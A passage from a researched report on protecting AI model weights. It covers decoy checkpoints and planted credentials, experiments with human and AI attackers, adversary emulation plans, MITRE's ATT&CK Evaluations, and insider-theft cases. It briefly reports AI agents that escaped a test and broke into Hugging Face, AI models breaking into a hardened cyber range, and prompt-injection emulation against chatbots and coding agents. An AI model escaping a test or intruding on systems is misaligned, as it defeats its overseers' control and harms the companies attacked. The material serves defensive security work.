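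An entry in D3FEND doesn't show that a defence works. Kaloroumakis and Smith catalogued ideas whether or not anyone had put them into practice, and they note that about 40% of patented US inventions go unused. The entry for Decoy Session Token cites a single patent.

### Engage and the purpose of a deception

Hutchins and colleagues already had a "deceive" column in their 2011 grid, but a defender also needs to decide what a deception is for. MITRE (2022) launched Engage that March to help with this. Its matrix has five columns: Prepare, Expose, Affect, Elicit and Understand. The outer two cover planning and analysis, and the middle three are goals for dealing with the attacker:

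- Expose: find out that an attacker is present. A planted credential could raise an alarm when someone tries it.
- Affect: make the attacker's work harder. Under the cap of 1 MB per second, a thief could spend 11.6 days copying a worthless terabyte.
- Elicit: learn how the attacker works, for instance by letting them continue in an isolated copy of the cluster.

Each goal has approaches, which are broad ways to pursue it, and activities, which are specific actions. Detect is an approach under the goal Expose. API Monitoring is the activity of watching the local programming interfaces that an attacker's tools might use. MITRE chooses activities by identifying the weakness that each ATT&CK technique creates for the attacker. For example, an attacker who collects passwords from files may have to try one to learn whether it is fake.

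Eliciting intelligence is the riskiest goal for an AI developer, because it means leaving an intruder active. On a cluster that can read real weights, the developer should cut off access as soon as it has good reason to think someone is stealing them. It can then study the intruder's methods from the logs.

### A decoy checkpoint and a planted credential

To detect an intruder searching the cluster for a way to reach the weights, the invented developer could plant a fake credential in a data-processing job's settings, the kind of place where the agents that broke into Hugging Face found real ones. The credential might be named to look as if it belongs to a backup service that can read the checkpoint store. Its account would have no permissions, and any attempt to use it would raise an alarm.

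The decoy checkpoint would sit in the store beside the real ones, with a plausible name, size and file layout. It should contain the weights of an old model that the developer has already published, so that its theft would do no harm. All jobs would have permission to read it, although none would need to.

Several decoys work better than one if the intruder has to search. If an intruder can read the whole store and opens checkpoints in random order, the chance of opening at least one of *d* decoys before the flagship is *d*/(*d* + 1), or 50% with one decoy and 80% with four. But an intruder who has taken over the flagship's training job can read the correct location from its settings, and the chance falls to zero. The decoys are little help against the last step of the standard example, though a planted credential might catch the intruder earlier.

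An alarm from the decoy credential proves that somebody or something obtained it and tried to use it, but not who used it or that they meant harm. If the developer plants a different credential in each place, the alarm also shows which copy leaked. The absence of an alarm proves even less, since an intruder with a better route doesn't need the decoy.

The idea that nobody legitimate touches a decoy is only roughly true:

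| Source of a false alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Cloud software automatically uses any credential it finds in a standard place | Store the planted one under a name that programs don't load by default |
| A backup program copies the whole store | Treat its normal copies as routine, but alert if they go to a new destination |
| A security scanner finds the credential and tests it | Register the credential with the team that runs the scanner |
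| A researcher opens the decoy while looking for an old model | Leave it out of the model list and out of shared example code |
| A coding agent finds the credential and tries it | Give agents their own accounts and tell them to use only assigned credentials |

If the backup program is set to skip the decoy, an intruder who reads its settings would see which checkpoint the developer considers worthless.

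The developer should tell all staff that decoys exist and that they must never use a credential they happen to find. Only a few people, including whoever is on call, need to know where the decoys are. When an alarm sounds, the on-call engineer can suspend the session and then ask its owner what happened, which delays a researcher who made an honest mistake by a few minutes.

A patient attacker can look for signs that a checkpoint is fake. A real one usually has a training job in the scheduler's records, test results and discussion among colleagues. The agents inside Hugging Face searched the company's Slack, so such checking is realistic. The developer could invent a history for the decoy, but every false record gives researchers another chance to come across the decoy by accident.

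The defender's response can also reveal the decoy. *Lessons Learned from SunDEW*, a 2020 paper on deception in web applications, notes that ending a session or blocking access might alert the attacker. This is usually acceptable when protecting model weights, and the developer can move the decoy afterwards.

### Experiments with human attackers

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a pilot in which three experienced testers attacked a working research network four times. At first they didn't know about the decoy machines, which made up 19% of the machines on the part of the network that contained them but attracted 83% of the testers' exploits. Knowing about the decoys made the testers more cautious but no better at spotting them. When the researchers removed the decoys and said they were still there, the testers confidently identified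 real machines as fake. After reading the decoy system's user guide before the last attack, the testers avoided detection but had to use slower, older methods.

The Tularosa study tested the idea with a control group and many more people. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 123 of the study's 139 professional testers, excluding sessions with problems and one ineligible person. Each participant spent a day attacking an identical simulated network of 50 real machines. Half the conditions added 50 decoys, which answered scans but could not be broken into. Participants in the "informed" conditions read that there might be deception on the network.

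One measure was how many alerts the participants set off by using EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, against real machines:

| Condition | Participants | Mean EternalBlue alerts on real machines |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not informed | 35 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, informed | 28 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not informed | 30 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, informed | 30 | 0.87 |

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. In the conditions with decoys, 52% of the commands that named a machine's address named a decoy's. Thirteen participants without decoys took valuable files, compared with six who faced them. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls the reduction in stolen files significant.

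Telling participants about deception when no decoys were present had no statistically significant effect. When decoys were present, informed participants set off their first alarm sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because some went looking for the deception. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who weren't informed. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as slower progress, but it could also mean informed participants were warier of the decoys.

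The decoys doubled the number of possible targets, so some of the delay may have come from having more machines to check. Ferguson-Walter replies that this is part of how decoys work. A bigger problem for an AI developer is that the participants had to explore an unfamiliar network, where scanning was enough to touch a decoy, while an intruder using a researcher's session may already know where to go.

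### Experiments with AI attackers

*Perry* (2025), which describes a framework for deception experiments, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an attacker. The model stole data in two of ten attempts without decoys and in none of 30 attempts against three deception strategies. About 90% of its commands went to decoys. These results are good evidence that decoys distract an attacker but weaker evidence that they prevent theft. If a strategy left the true success rate at 20%, ten attempts would still produce no thefts about 11% of the time.

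Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of deception from that of ordinary repairs. A small AI model attacked a mock service that leaked a real key, with 20 sessions in each condition:

| Condition | Sessions in which data left | Sessions in which the system cut off the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 | 0 |
| Leak closed and a fake key planted there | 0 | 19 |

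Closing the leak produced all the prevention Ghifiardi could measure, and the fake key helped with detection. In an earlier trial, a different model went straight to the real key without using decoys placed elsewhere. Decoys are therefore more useful where an attacker has to look than beside an easier route.

In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it and lost its access. An AI developer may have thousands of agents running, so this could become its main source of false alarms. Ghifiardi's system blocked the client for 15 minutes, which is sensible when the alarm might be false.

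These models were much weaker than today's leading ones, and in the 60 sessions Ghifiardi told the attacker which routes to try. Stronger attackers might waste less time on decoys. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites Cordeiro and colleagues, who found that prompting can make agents good at recognising honeypots.

### Cost, law, trust and evidence

Ferguson-Walter accepts that a realistic honeypot is too expensive for many organisations, but argues that simple decoys and planted data are cheap. SC Media's *MITRE's new deception framework* raises the worry that deception is too complex for less experienced security teams. Maretta Morovitz, who led Engage, replied that technically simple activities are often enough. That seems right for a planted credential, which might take an afternoon to set up. The continuing work is keeping the register and answering alarms. If 20 credentials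 each cause two false alarms a year, and each alarm takes an hour to check, the checks take 40 hours a year.

The legal risk depends on what the deception does. An alarm on the developer's own systems raises few problems beyond the usual rules on monitoring staff. Code hidden in a decoy checkpoint to damage a thief's computer could break the law, so the developer should leave it out. Letting an intruder continue in order to gather intelligence is also hard to defend if the intruder can reach customers' data. Entrapment wouldn't normally apply to a company's decoy, because in US law it is a defence against inducement by the government.

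Researchers may reasonably resent traps in the systems they use every day. Developers could ease that resentment by announcing the policy, responding to a first alarm by asking the employee about it, and promising not to use decoys to test employees' curiosity. The Tularosa results suggest that deception can still work when people are told about it, but the participants received only a vague warning, and the pilot's testers evaded detection once they knew how the alarms worked.

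The lack of evidence from working companies is harder to answer. MITRE said in its launch announcement that deception could halve the cost of a data breach, but the experiments above measured attackers' behaviour in tests, not breach costs. None of them used a decoy checkpoint. A developer can still justify a few planted credentials as cheap extra alarms, provided it tests them and doesn't delay fixing its permissions. They belong under detection in the gap table and shouldn't change the prevention score.

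## Testing controls by imitating known attackers

The detection rules, the decoys and the requirements for the checkpoint store each have their own test. But an intruder uses several techniques in a row, and a control that works alone may fail once an earlier step has given the intruder the right credential. Adversary emulation tests the whole sequence. Authorised testers copy a particular attacker's known behaviour step by step, and the developer records which steps its controls stopped, which ones set off an alarm and how quickly someone responded.

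Other kinds of test answer different questions:

| Test | What the testers do | What the invented developer might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Run software that looks for known flaws and bad settings | A notebook server has missed an update |
| Single-technique test | Carry out one technique in one way | The store refuses a job that asks for another run's checkpoint |
| Adversary emulation | Follow a known attacker's techniques in order | A session stolen from a laptop still opens the cluster an hour later |
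| Open-ended red-team exercise | Pursue a goal by any permitted route | A forgotten backup holds a copy of the weights |

In a purple-team exercise, the attackers (the "red team") and the defenders (the "blue team") work together. A tester announces and carries out a step, and the defenders look for it in their logs. If they find nothing, they fix the detection rule or the logging, and the tester repeats the step. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Maturing Threat Informed Adversary Emulation with ATT&CK* recommends testing a sequence of techniques this way to find chances to detect attacks earlier and, over time, to identify the steps that many attacks share.

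However, analysts who know an attack is coming will watch for it. A purple-team exercise on a weekday afternoon would probably not have revealed that Hugging Face's weekend alert would page nobody. Once the rules work, the developer should repeat the test at night without warning the people on call.

### Building an emulation plan

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) has 11 full plans, each following one group from first access to its final goal. It also has 12 "micro" plans for behaviour that many groups share, such as clearing logs. The Center bases the plans on public reporting, labels the steps with ATT&CK techniques and supplies the code to run them.

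One full plan covers Wizard Spider, a Russia-based criminal group, which MITRE also imitated in a 2022 test of security products. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, reconstruct the scenarios from that test, which show what goes into a plan:

1. Choose a group. Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, explains that MITRE's analysts survey common threats, then study intelligence reports, malware samples and alerts to pick one.
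2. Put its techniques in order. In the first Wizard Spider scenario, an emailed document brings in a malicious program, which contacts a control server and later searches for credentials in the victim's email software. The second scenario starts with a remote login that uses those credentials. The login looks ordinary unless the defender connects it to the theft.
3. Set the procedures. The testers decide exactly how they will carry out each technique. MITRE builds its own tools to imitate the group's.
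4. Agree safety limits. The developer lists the accounts and machines the testers may touch, names someone who can stop the exercise, and decides what happens if the testers come across a real intruder.
5. Record the expected traces. Before the test, the defenders write down what each step should leave in which log. Otherwise they may count any alert that happens to fire as a success.

Public reports don't cover everything a group did, so whoever writes the test plan has to fill the gaps. Sophos' *Game of clones*, a participant's account of MITRE's 2025 test, gives two examples of what can result. The part based on the criminal group Scattered Spider left out the password-stealing malware that investigators have seen the group use. In another part, the attacker went from the first infected computer straight to the server that controls the network's logins, without stealing a more powerful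 account on the way. A developer that passed such a test would not learn from it whether its controls work against the missing step.

### An exercise for the route to the checkpoint store

For its own exercise, the invented developer could create a test researcher, a test training job and a 10 GB dummy checkpoint, all under the same rules as the real ones. The dummy should contain random numbers so that the testers can't compress the file before copying it. Under the cap of 1 MB per second, copying the whole file out would take 2.8 hours.

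| Stage | Technique | Expected detection | Response deadline | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester uses a copy of the test researcher's session | Web Session Cookie (T1550.004) | One session on two devices | 10 minutes | The cluster refuses the copy, or someone ends the session in time |
| The tester looks around the cluster | Container and Resource Discovery (T1613) | A researcher's account listing other teams' jobs | 30 minutes | The account sees only its own team's jobs, and someone contacts its owner |
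| The tester tries to run altered code as the test job | Deploy Container (T1610) | A change with no second approver | None, because the control should prevent it | The altered code doesn't run |
| The test job reads the dummy checkpoint | Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | A read with no restart or planned move in the scheduler's records | 15 minutes | Someone suspends the job in time |
| The tester copies the dummy to an outside account with the same provider | Transfer Data to Cloud Account (T1537) | A copy request that names an unknown account | 15 minutes | No data arrives, and someone investigates |
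| The tester sends the dummy out over the network | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | A growing total sent to a new destination | 1 hour from the first byte | At most 3.6 GB arrives |

If the cluster rejects the copied session, the exercise leader should record that the control passed and then give the tester a working session. Otherwise the later controls would go untested. MITRE's product tests are arranged similarly. According to Shen and colleagues, the attack runs uninterrupted to the end in the detection tests, while the defenders may block it in the protection tests.

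The deadlines suit an attacker who works at human speed, but the agents inside Hugging Face sometimes moved faster than anyone could respond to an alarm. If the attacker's next step could take seconds, the developer needs a control that prevents it, as it does at the third stage.

A single pass is weak evidence for a control that depends on people. A storage rule usually works the same way until somebody changes it, but an engineer may answer one alarm promptly and sleep through the next. If the team meets a deadline in ten out of ten independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05). After 30 passes in a row, that upper limit falls to about 10%.

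### What the public ATT&CK Evaluations measure

MITRE has run emulations against commercial security products since 2018, in a programme called ATT&CK Evaluations. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE attacks a test network it has built. The vendors receive a document setting out the scope but don't know which techniques MITRE will choose, as technical lead Lex Crumpton explained in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*.

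For each step, MITRE records how much the product detected. In the 2022 categories, "telemetry" meant that the product recorded the event without flagging it as malicious. "General" meant that it raised an alarm, "tactic" meant that the alarm also identified the attacker's purpose, and "technique" meant that it identified both the purpose and the method.

In its 2025 Enterprise round, MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda, an espionage group backed by the Chinese state, and included attacks on cloud services for the first time. Eleven vendors took part, and MITRE released the results on 10 December 2025.

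The Scattered Spider scenario closely resembles the route from the laptop to the checkpoint store. As Sophos describes it, the attacker used a false login page to steal an employee's session, used the session to reach the company's cloud account, collected stored secrets and copied files to a storage account outside the company. Two details could improve the developer's own exercise. The attacker registered a new device with the login system, so a rule that admits only registered devices would not have stopped the attack if a stolen session was enough to register one. The attacker also set the victim's mailbox to delete some warning emails, so alarms should go somewhere that the affected employee's account can't change.

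But the stolen files came from a code repository and a project-tracking tool. Sophos's account doesn't include a training job with standing permission to read checkpoints, so the developer would have to write the middle steps of its plan itself.

MITRE doesn't rank the products. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* picks out some differences:

- CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of detections for each scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. Forrester thinks the low numbers mostly reflect better grouping of related alerts.
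- In a test that consisted entirely of harmless activity, the products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of it.
- Many products had trouble with devices that didn't run the vendor's software.
- MITRE dropped one of the seven protection tests, in which an attacker changed which identity systems the company trusted, because it was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration.

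The dropped test matters to an AI developer because someone who can change the identity provider's trust settings may be able to log in as anyone. The result also suggests that a commercial product won't reliably recognise such a change, so the developer should require a second person to approve it.

### Vendors leave, and researchers question the scores

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that MITRE's Enterprise evaluation had 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from the 2025 round. In *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, Selvaraj (2025) said the company wanted to focus its resources on its own security programme and products. The other two companies also cited other priorities. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told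 Poireault's magazine that MITRE tries to make the test harder each year and sometimes gets the balance wrong.

Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Sophos and others have since joined PIVOT, a test by the British company SE Labs that also imitates known groups. SE Labs follows each attack to the end to distinguish products that stop an intruder from those that detect one but let the attack continue. It expects to publish results in January 2027. MITRE's programme continues, and Field Effect (2026) has announced it will take part in the 2026 round.

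Shen and colleagues analysed the first four rounds, from 2018 to 2022. They object that MITRE published a score for each step with little interpretation and changed its categories between rounds, which makes it hard to compare one year with another. Vendors could also choose the most flattering way to count. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of a round based on the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, but those steps contained 174 smaller ones:

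| How to count CrowdStrike's result | Score |
|---|---|
| Main steps detected, as CrowdStrike claimed | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Smaller steps that the product recorded | 152 of 174 (87%) |
| Smaller steps that raised an alarm | 64 of 174 (37%) |

An alarm on every smaller step might be a nuisance, so 37% isn't necessarily a bad result. It is a very different claim from 100%, though. To show how informative the detections are, Shen and colleagues propose a "confidence" score:

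confidence = (4 × technique + 3 × tactic + 2 × general + 1 × telemetry) / (4 × visible steps)

The first four terms are the numbers of detections of each kind. A product that records 100 steps but recognises none as malicious scores 25%, while one that also identifies the technique every time scores 100%. Both would have perfect visibility. Shen and colleagues chose the weights by judgement and say others could adjust them.

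Shen and colleagues also found evidence for testing whole sequences. In the 2022 protection tests, 21 of 22 products blocked each of the first two attacks. MITRE then split one longer attack into four tests, and only 12 products blocked the shortest part, which had two steps. The researchers argue that the products needed more of the sequence to recognise an attack. Some of the parts also used stealthier methods, so the split may not explain the whole drop. Still, a developer that tests only single techniques could underestimate a product that works by connecting events.

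When choosing a product, the developer should ignore the headline percentage and look up the test steps that resemble the attack route it expects. It should check whether the product raised an alarm in time, whether the vendor changed settings during the test, and what harmless activity the product blocked.

### How far public plans reach an AI developer

None of the library's 23 plans describes a group that targets AI developers. The closest plan is the micro plan for data exfiltration, in which the attacker finds, gathers, compresses and exfiltrates sensitive files. A developer could join it to the early part of the Scattered Spider scenario and write its own cluster stages.

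MITRE has begun work on emulating attacks on AI systems, but the first scenarios from its research centre's Secure AI project covered prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, as Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026. The team designed the scenarios to work with different models, and planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automating emulations. A developer could adapt such a scenario to check whether its coding agents follow hidden instructions, but it wouldn't test whether a hijacked training job can steal a checkpoint. Sundar also listed broader tools for emulating attacks on AI systems among the centre's plans for 2026.

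OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it was working with the consultancy SpecterOps on continuous simulated attacks against its corporate, cloud and production systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for periodic independent tests by expert red-teamers. Outsiders can't judge either company's defences without knowing what the testers tried and how far they got.

### The case for open-ended testing

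If the developer passes an exercise based on Scattered Spider, it has good evidence that its controls work against the procedures in that exercise, but much weaker evidence about anything else. Passing it 30 times gives no evidence about routes the plan omits. Cathedral's agents, for example, entered Anthropic's business systems through a supplier's software, a route that the exercise for the checkpoint store wouldn't have tested.

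A stronger attacker may not need a known weakness. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human direction. The UK's AI Security Institute had hardened the network and planted no route for them to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A simulated network may lack a real company's staff and monitoring, but the models still had to find a route that no emulation plan could have listed.

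Open-ended exercises also show how defenders perform when they don't know what to expect. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), red teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained control of the network domains of two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

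Open-ended exercises cost more than scripted tests, their results depend on the testers' skill, and a developer can't easily repeat one to see whether a repair worked. A team that fails to reach the dummy checkpoint in three weeks may simply have run out of time. The developer therefore also needs emulation. When testers find a new route in an open-ended exercise, the security team can turn it into a scripted test and run it after every major change to the cluster.

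AI agents could make open-ended testing much cheaper, but they need strict limits, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. A developer that tests with agents should run them in a separate copy of the cluster, with no real credentials and no outside connection.

The starting point should also vary. One team might begin with a stolen session, another with access to a supplier's software, and a third with an ordinary employee's account and permissions, so that it doesn't need to break in.

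## Insiders and the limits of intrusion stages

A tester who starts with an ordinary employee's account can skip the first six stages of the kill chain, and so can an employee who decides to steal. The argument that intrusion stages are a poor way to find insiders goes like this:

1. The kill chain helps defenders find attackers by what they have to do to get in.
2. An insider is already in.
3. Most stages are therefore missing from an insider's theft, and the rest look like normal work.

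The first premise is true of every stage except the last. The rest of the argument depends on the type of insider:

| Insider | Already in? | What happens to the early stages | Where to find traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious employee | Yes | They don't occur | Records of reading and copying |
| Recruited or coerced employee | Yes, but the recruiter isn't | The recruiter still has to pick a target, make contact and give instructions | Private phones, personal email and bank accounts |
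| Outsider hired under a false identity | Not until the company hires them | They take place during recruitment | Applications, interviews and identity checks |

The argument is strongest for malicious employees, but even their theft only partly resembles normal work. An engineer may read design documents every day but has little reason to copy them to a personal account.

A company's logs show only part of what a recruited employee and an outside accomplice do together. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* summarises charges that two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. Twitter could have logged the employees' lookups of user data, but not the payments that one employee allegedly received from a Saudi official. A coerced employee may want help, so a developer should let staff report being approached without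 fear of losing their jobs.

A false hire can be detected before gaining access. RAND's 2024 list of attack vectors includes placing a candidate, who has to get through an application and interviews. The recruitment team sees these steps, but the security team usually doesn't. A developer can check identity documents in person and confirm that the person who collects the laptop is the one it interviewed. After that, the false hire looks like any other employee. An outsider with stolen credentials also looks like staff, but the account's real owner can deny having logged in.

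### Linwei Ding's uploads

In May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began taking confidential documents about the company's AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He continued until May 2023. The trade secrets concerned chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, not model weights.

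Prosecutors have given several figures for the amount. The figure in the indictment is more than 1,000 files. At a later hearing, government lawyers put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which perhaps includes only pages containing trade secrets.

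A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

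Here is how the acts that prosecutors described fit the kill chain and ATT&CK:

| Act | Kill chain stage | Closest ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed a senior job with a Chinese start-up | None | None |
| Opened documents he had permission to read | Actions on objectives | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) |
| Copied material into Notes | Actions on objectives | Local Data Staging (T1074.001) |
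| Converted the notes to PDFs | Actions on objectives | No clean match |
| Uploaded the PDFs to a personal account | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002) |
| Had a colleague scan his badge while he was in China | None | None |
| Signed a statement that he had deleted all of Google's material | None | None |

Ding's actions match only one of the seven kill chain stages and clearly fit only two of ATT&CK's 15 tactics, Collection and Exfiltration. He did not need Initial Access, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation or Lateral Movement, because Google had given him an account and the associated permissions. The Valid Accounts technique (T1078) does not fit because it describes attackers who obtain and abuse credentials, and Ding used his own.

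Google already had many of the controls on a typical checklist. It logged file transfers to outside storage, restricted the documents to staff whose work related to them, and compared login locations with badge records. It still didn't discover the main uploads until 29 December 2023, which was 587 days after the first and 241 days after the last.

On 2 December, Ding uploaded a further, smaller set of files to a second personal account while he was in China, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. Google searched his network history only after learning, three weeks later, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up. The search revealed the earlier uploads. A company that kept logs for just 90 days, the minimum in the INFORM questionnaire, would no longer have had any record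 of them.

### A recorder behind a television

A network log would have been even less useful in a case at OpenAI. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that around 30 September, staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered research, product plans and dealings with governments.

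US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent unless convicted. Prosecutors allege that cameras showed him on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, adds that he allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. On 5 October, he allegedly returned to look behind the television, and security staff found a similar recorder in his unattended bag.

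Prosecutors later alleged that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). If so, he might be a recruited insider, but contact alone wouldn't show that anyone had directed him.

A recorder hidden in a meeting room can save to a memory card without access to any computer or network, so two ATT&CK entries that sound relevant don't cover it. Audio Capture (T1123) covers the use of a computer's own microphone or similar equipment, and Hardware Additions (T1200) covers devices that give an attacker access to a computer or network. An insider's questions about meeting rooms might appear in a log, but employees often ask where meetings are. Locks, cameras and regular searches of the room are better defences, along with a rule against discussing the most sensitive research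 in rooms that many people can enter.

### A catalogue of insider techniques

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense keeps a separate catalogue of the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) that insiders use on company computers. The catalogue, the *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base*, lists its sources as data from insider incidents, lessons learned and ATT&CK itself. *MITRE partners build insider threat knowledge base* names Citigroup, Microsoft, Verizon and JP Morgan Chase among the supporters of the first version.

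According to CrowdStrike, which took part, that version identified the techniques insiders used most across many industries and added mitigations. It covered only acts that a security team could observe in IT systems. Many of the techniques are ordinary on their own. Sundar mentions compressing files and running ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings, and counts dozens of sequences in which insiders used such steps to do harm.

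An AI developer could use the catalogue to check whether it would notice someone collecting and uploading documents as Ding did. It would be little help with the badge scans or the recorder, because neither is a technique used on a computer.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base v2.0.0* (2024) added "Observable Human Indicators". The Center defines these as objective or quantifiable facts about a person, their job or their role. Length of service might qualify. The definition excludes beliefs, feelings and opinions, and anything related to race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age or disability.

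The Center hopes to learn from these facts what kinds of people are more likely to become insider threats. To do that, it would also need the same facts about employees who did nothing wrong. If 60% of known insiders at a company had been in their jobs for less than two years, but so had 60% of all staff, the figure would not suggest that newer employees are a greater risk.

For 2026, Sundar planned to apply the Center's work on ambiguous techniques to the insider data, to find the context that separates a harmful act from an ordinary one. For a compressed folder, that context might be whether the files belong to the employee's project and whether the employee has just resigned. The Center also planned to define what a company needs before it can use the results. These were only plans, so the catalogue may not yet help developers make such distinctions.

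### Models that begin with the person

The critical-path model, which the psychologist Eric Shaw helped develop, begins much earlier. Someone with certain vulnerabilities comes under stress, perhaps from debt or a missed promotion, and starts behaving in worrying ways. The employer ignores this or handles it badly, and the person eventually does harm. A manager who follows this model might be able to help before the person copies a file.

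Greitzer (2022) cites a study by Shaw and Fischer in which eight of ten insider espionage or sabotage cases had social or organisational warning signs that the employer could have addressed. But the study looked at people who had already done harm. Suppose 20% of all staff show similar signs at some point. In a company of 5,000 people with five insiders, about 1,000 innocent people would show the signs, along with four of the insiders, so only about one in 250 people with the signs would be an insider.

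MITRE also runs the Insider Threat Framework Initiative, which combines psychological and social factors with physical and digital ones. MITRE criticises existing frameworks for ignoring psychological and social factors, looking only at computers or relying on poor data.

Personal stress may help explain a coerced employee's actions, but a false hire could be calm and well paid. Prosecutors described Ding's motives mostly in terms of opportunity, including a job offer of about $14,800 a month. The offer does not fit the timing well, because his first upload came about three weeks before the first email about the job cited in the indictment.

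Intent is also hard to prove afterwards. Chhabria told prosecutors that he couldn't easily infer what Ding intended in April 2023 from Ding's actions that autumn. The prosecutors had evidence from seized devices and private accounts, and an 11-day trial to present it. A security team with a few log entries should expect even more difficulty proving intent. It can treat warning signs as a reason to offer an employee support, but it should base accusations on what the employee did.

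### Controls for people who already have access

Giving staff access only to what they need limits what any of the three types of insider can take. Google restricted its documents to relevant staff, including Ding. But three of the seven categories of stolen secrets concerned TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while his duties included writing software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company. If he didn't need the TPU designs, narrower permissions would have kept them from him. Permissions that expire when a project ends would also help.

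Two-person approval for rare acts, such as exporting model weights, means that a lone insider has to persuade or deceive someone. This can fail because people do favours for colleagues. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked for the scans to make it look as though he was in the office. The person asking for approval therefore shouldn't choose who gives it, and the approver should see exactly what will leave and where it will go.

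A cap on outbound data would have done almost nothing to stop Ding. If each of the 1,255 PDFs was 1 MB, uploading them all at 1 MB per second would take 21 minutes, and he averaged fewer than four a day. A limit on bulk copying therefore has to count documents per person over months. At his average rate, an alert set at 200 confidential documents would have gone off after about 55 days, though a tool that recognises only original files might have missed his notes. Blocking all uploads from work laptops to personal accounts is simpler. An employee could still photograph the screen, but 14,000 pages at ten seconds each would take about 39 hours.

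Departure procedures need to begin before an employee's last day. Ding signed his statement about deleting Google's material on 8 December 2023 and resigned on 26 December. According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement. Google couldn't have blocked that download because it controlled neither the account nor the computer. But a search of his full upload history on 8 December would probably have revealed the files he had already uploaded. When a developer finds an unauthorised copy or receives a resignation from someone with sensitive access, it should run that search and immediately limit the person's access to what their remaining work requires.

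### Suspicion of innocent staff

Any test for insiders has to deal with the fact that there are very few of them. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom five are insiders, and a test catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

| | Insiders | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 4,995 |
| Flagged | 4 or 5 | About 100 |
| Not flagged | 0 or 1 | About 4,895 |

About one in 23 flagged people is an insider. If the company has only one insider, the figure falls to about one in 112. If the company repeats the test every month and the false alarms fall on different people each time, the test will flag nearly a quarter of the staff within a year.

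A quick check of records can reduce the damage. If it clears 90% of the innocent people, for example by confirming that a manager had asked for the copies, about ten false alarms remain alongside the four or five real ones. Investigators can do this check without telling an employee's colleagues or reading private messages.

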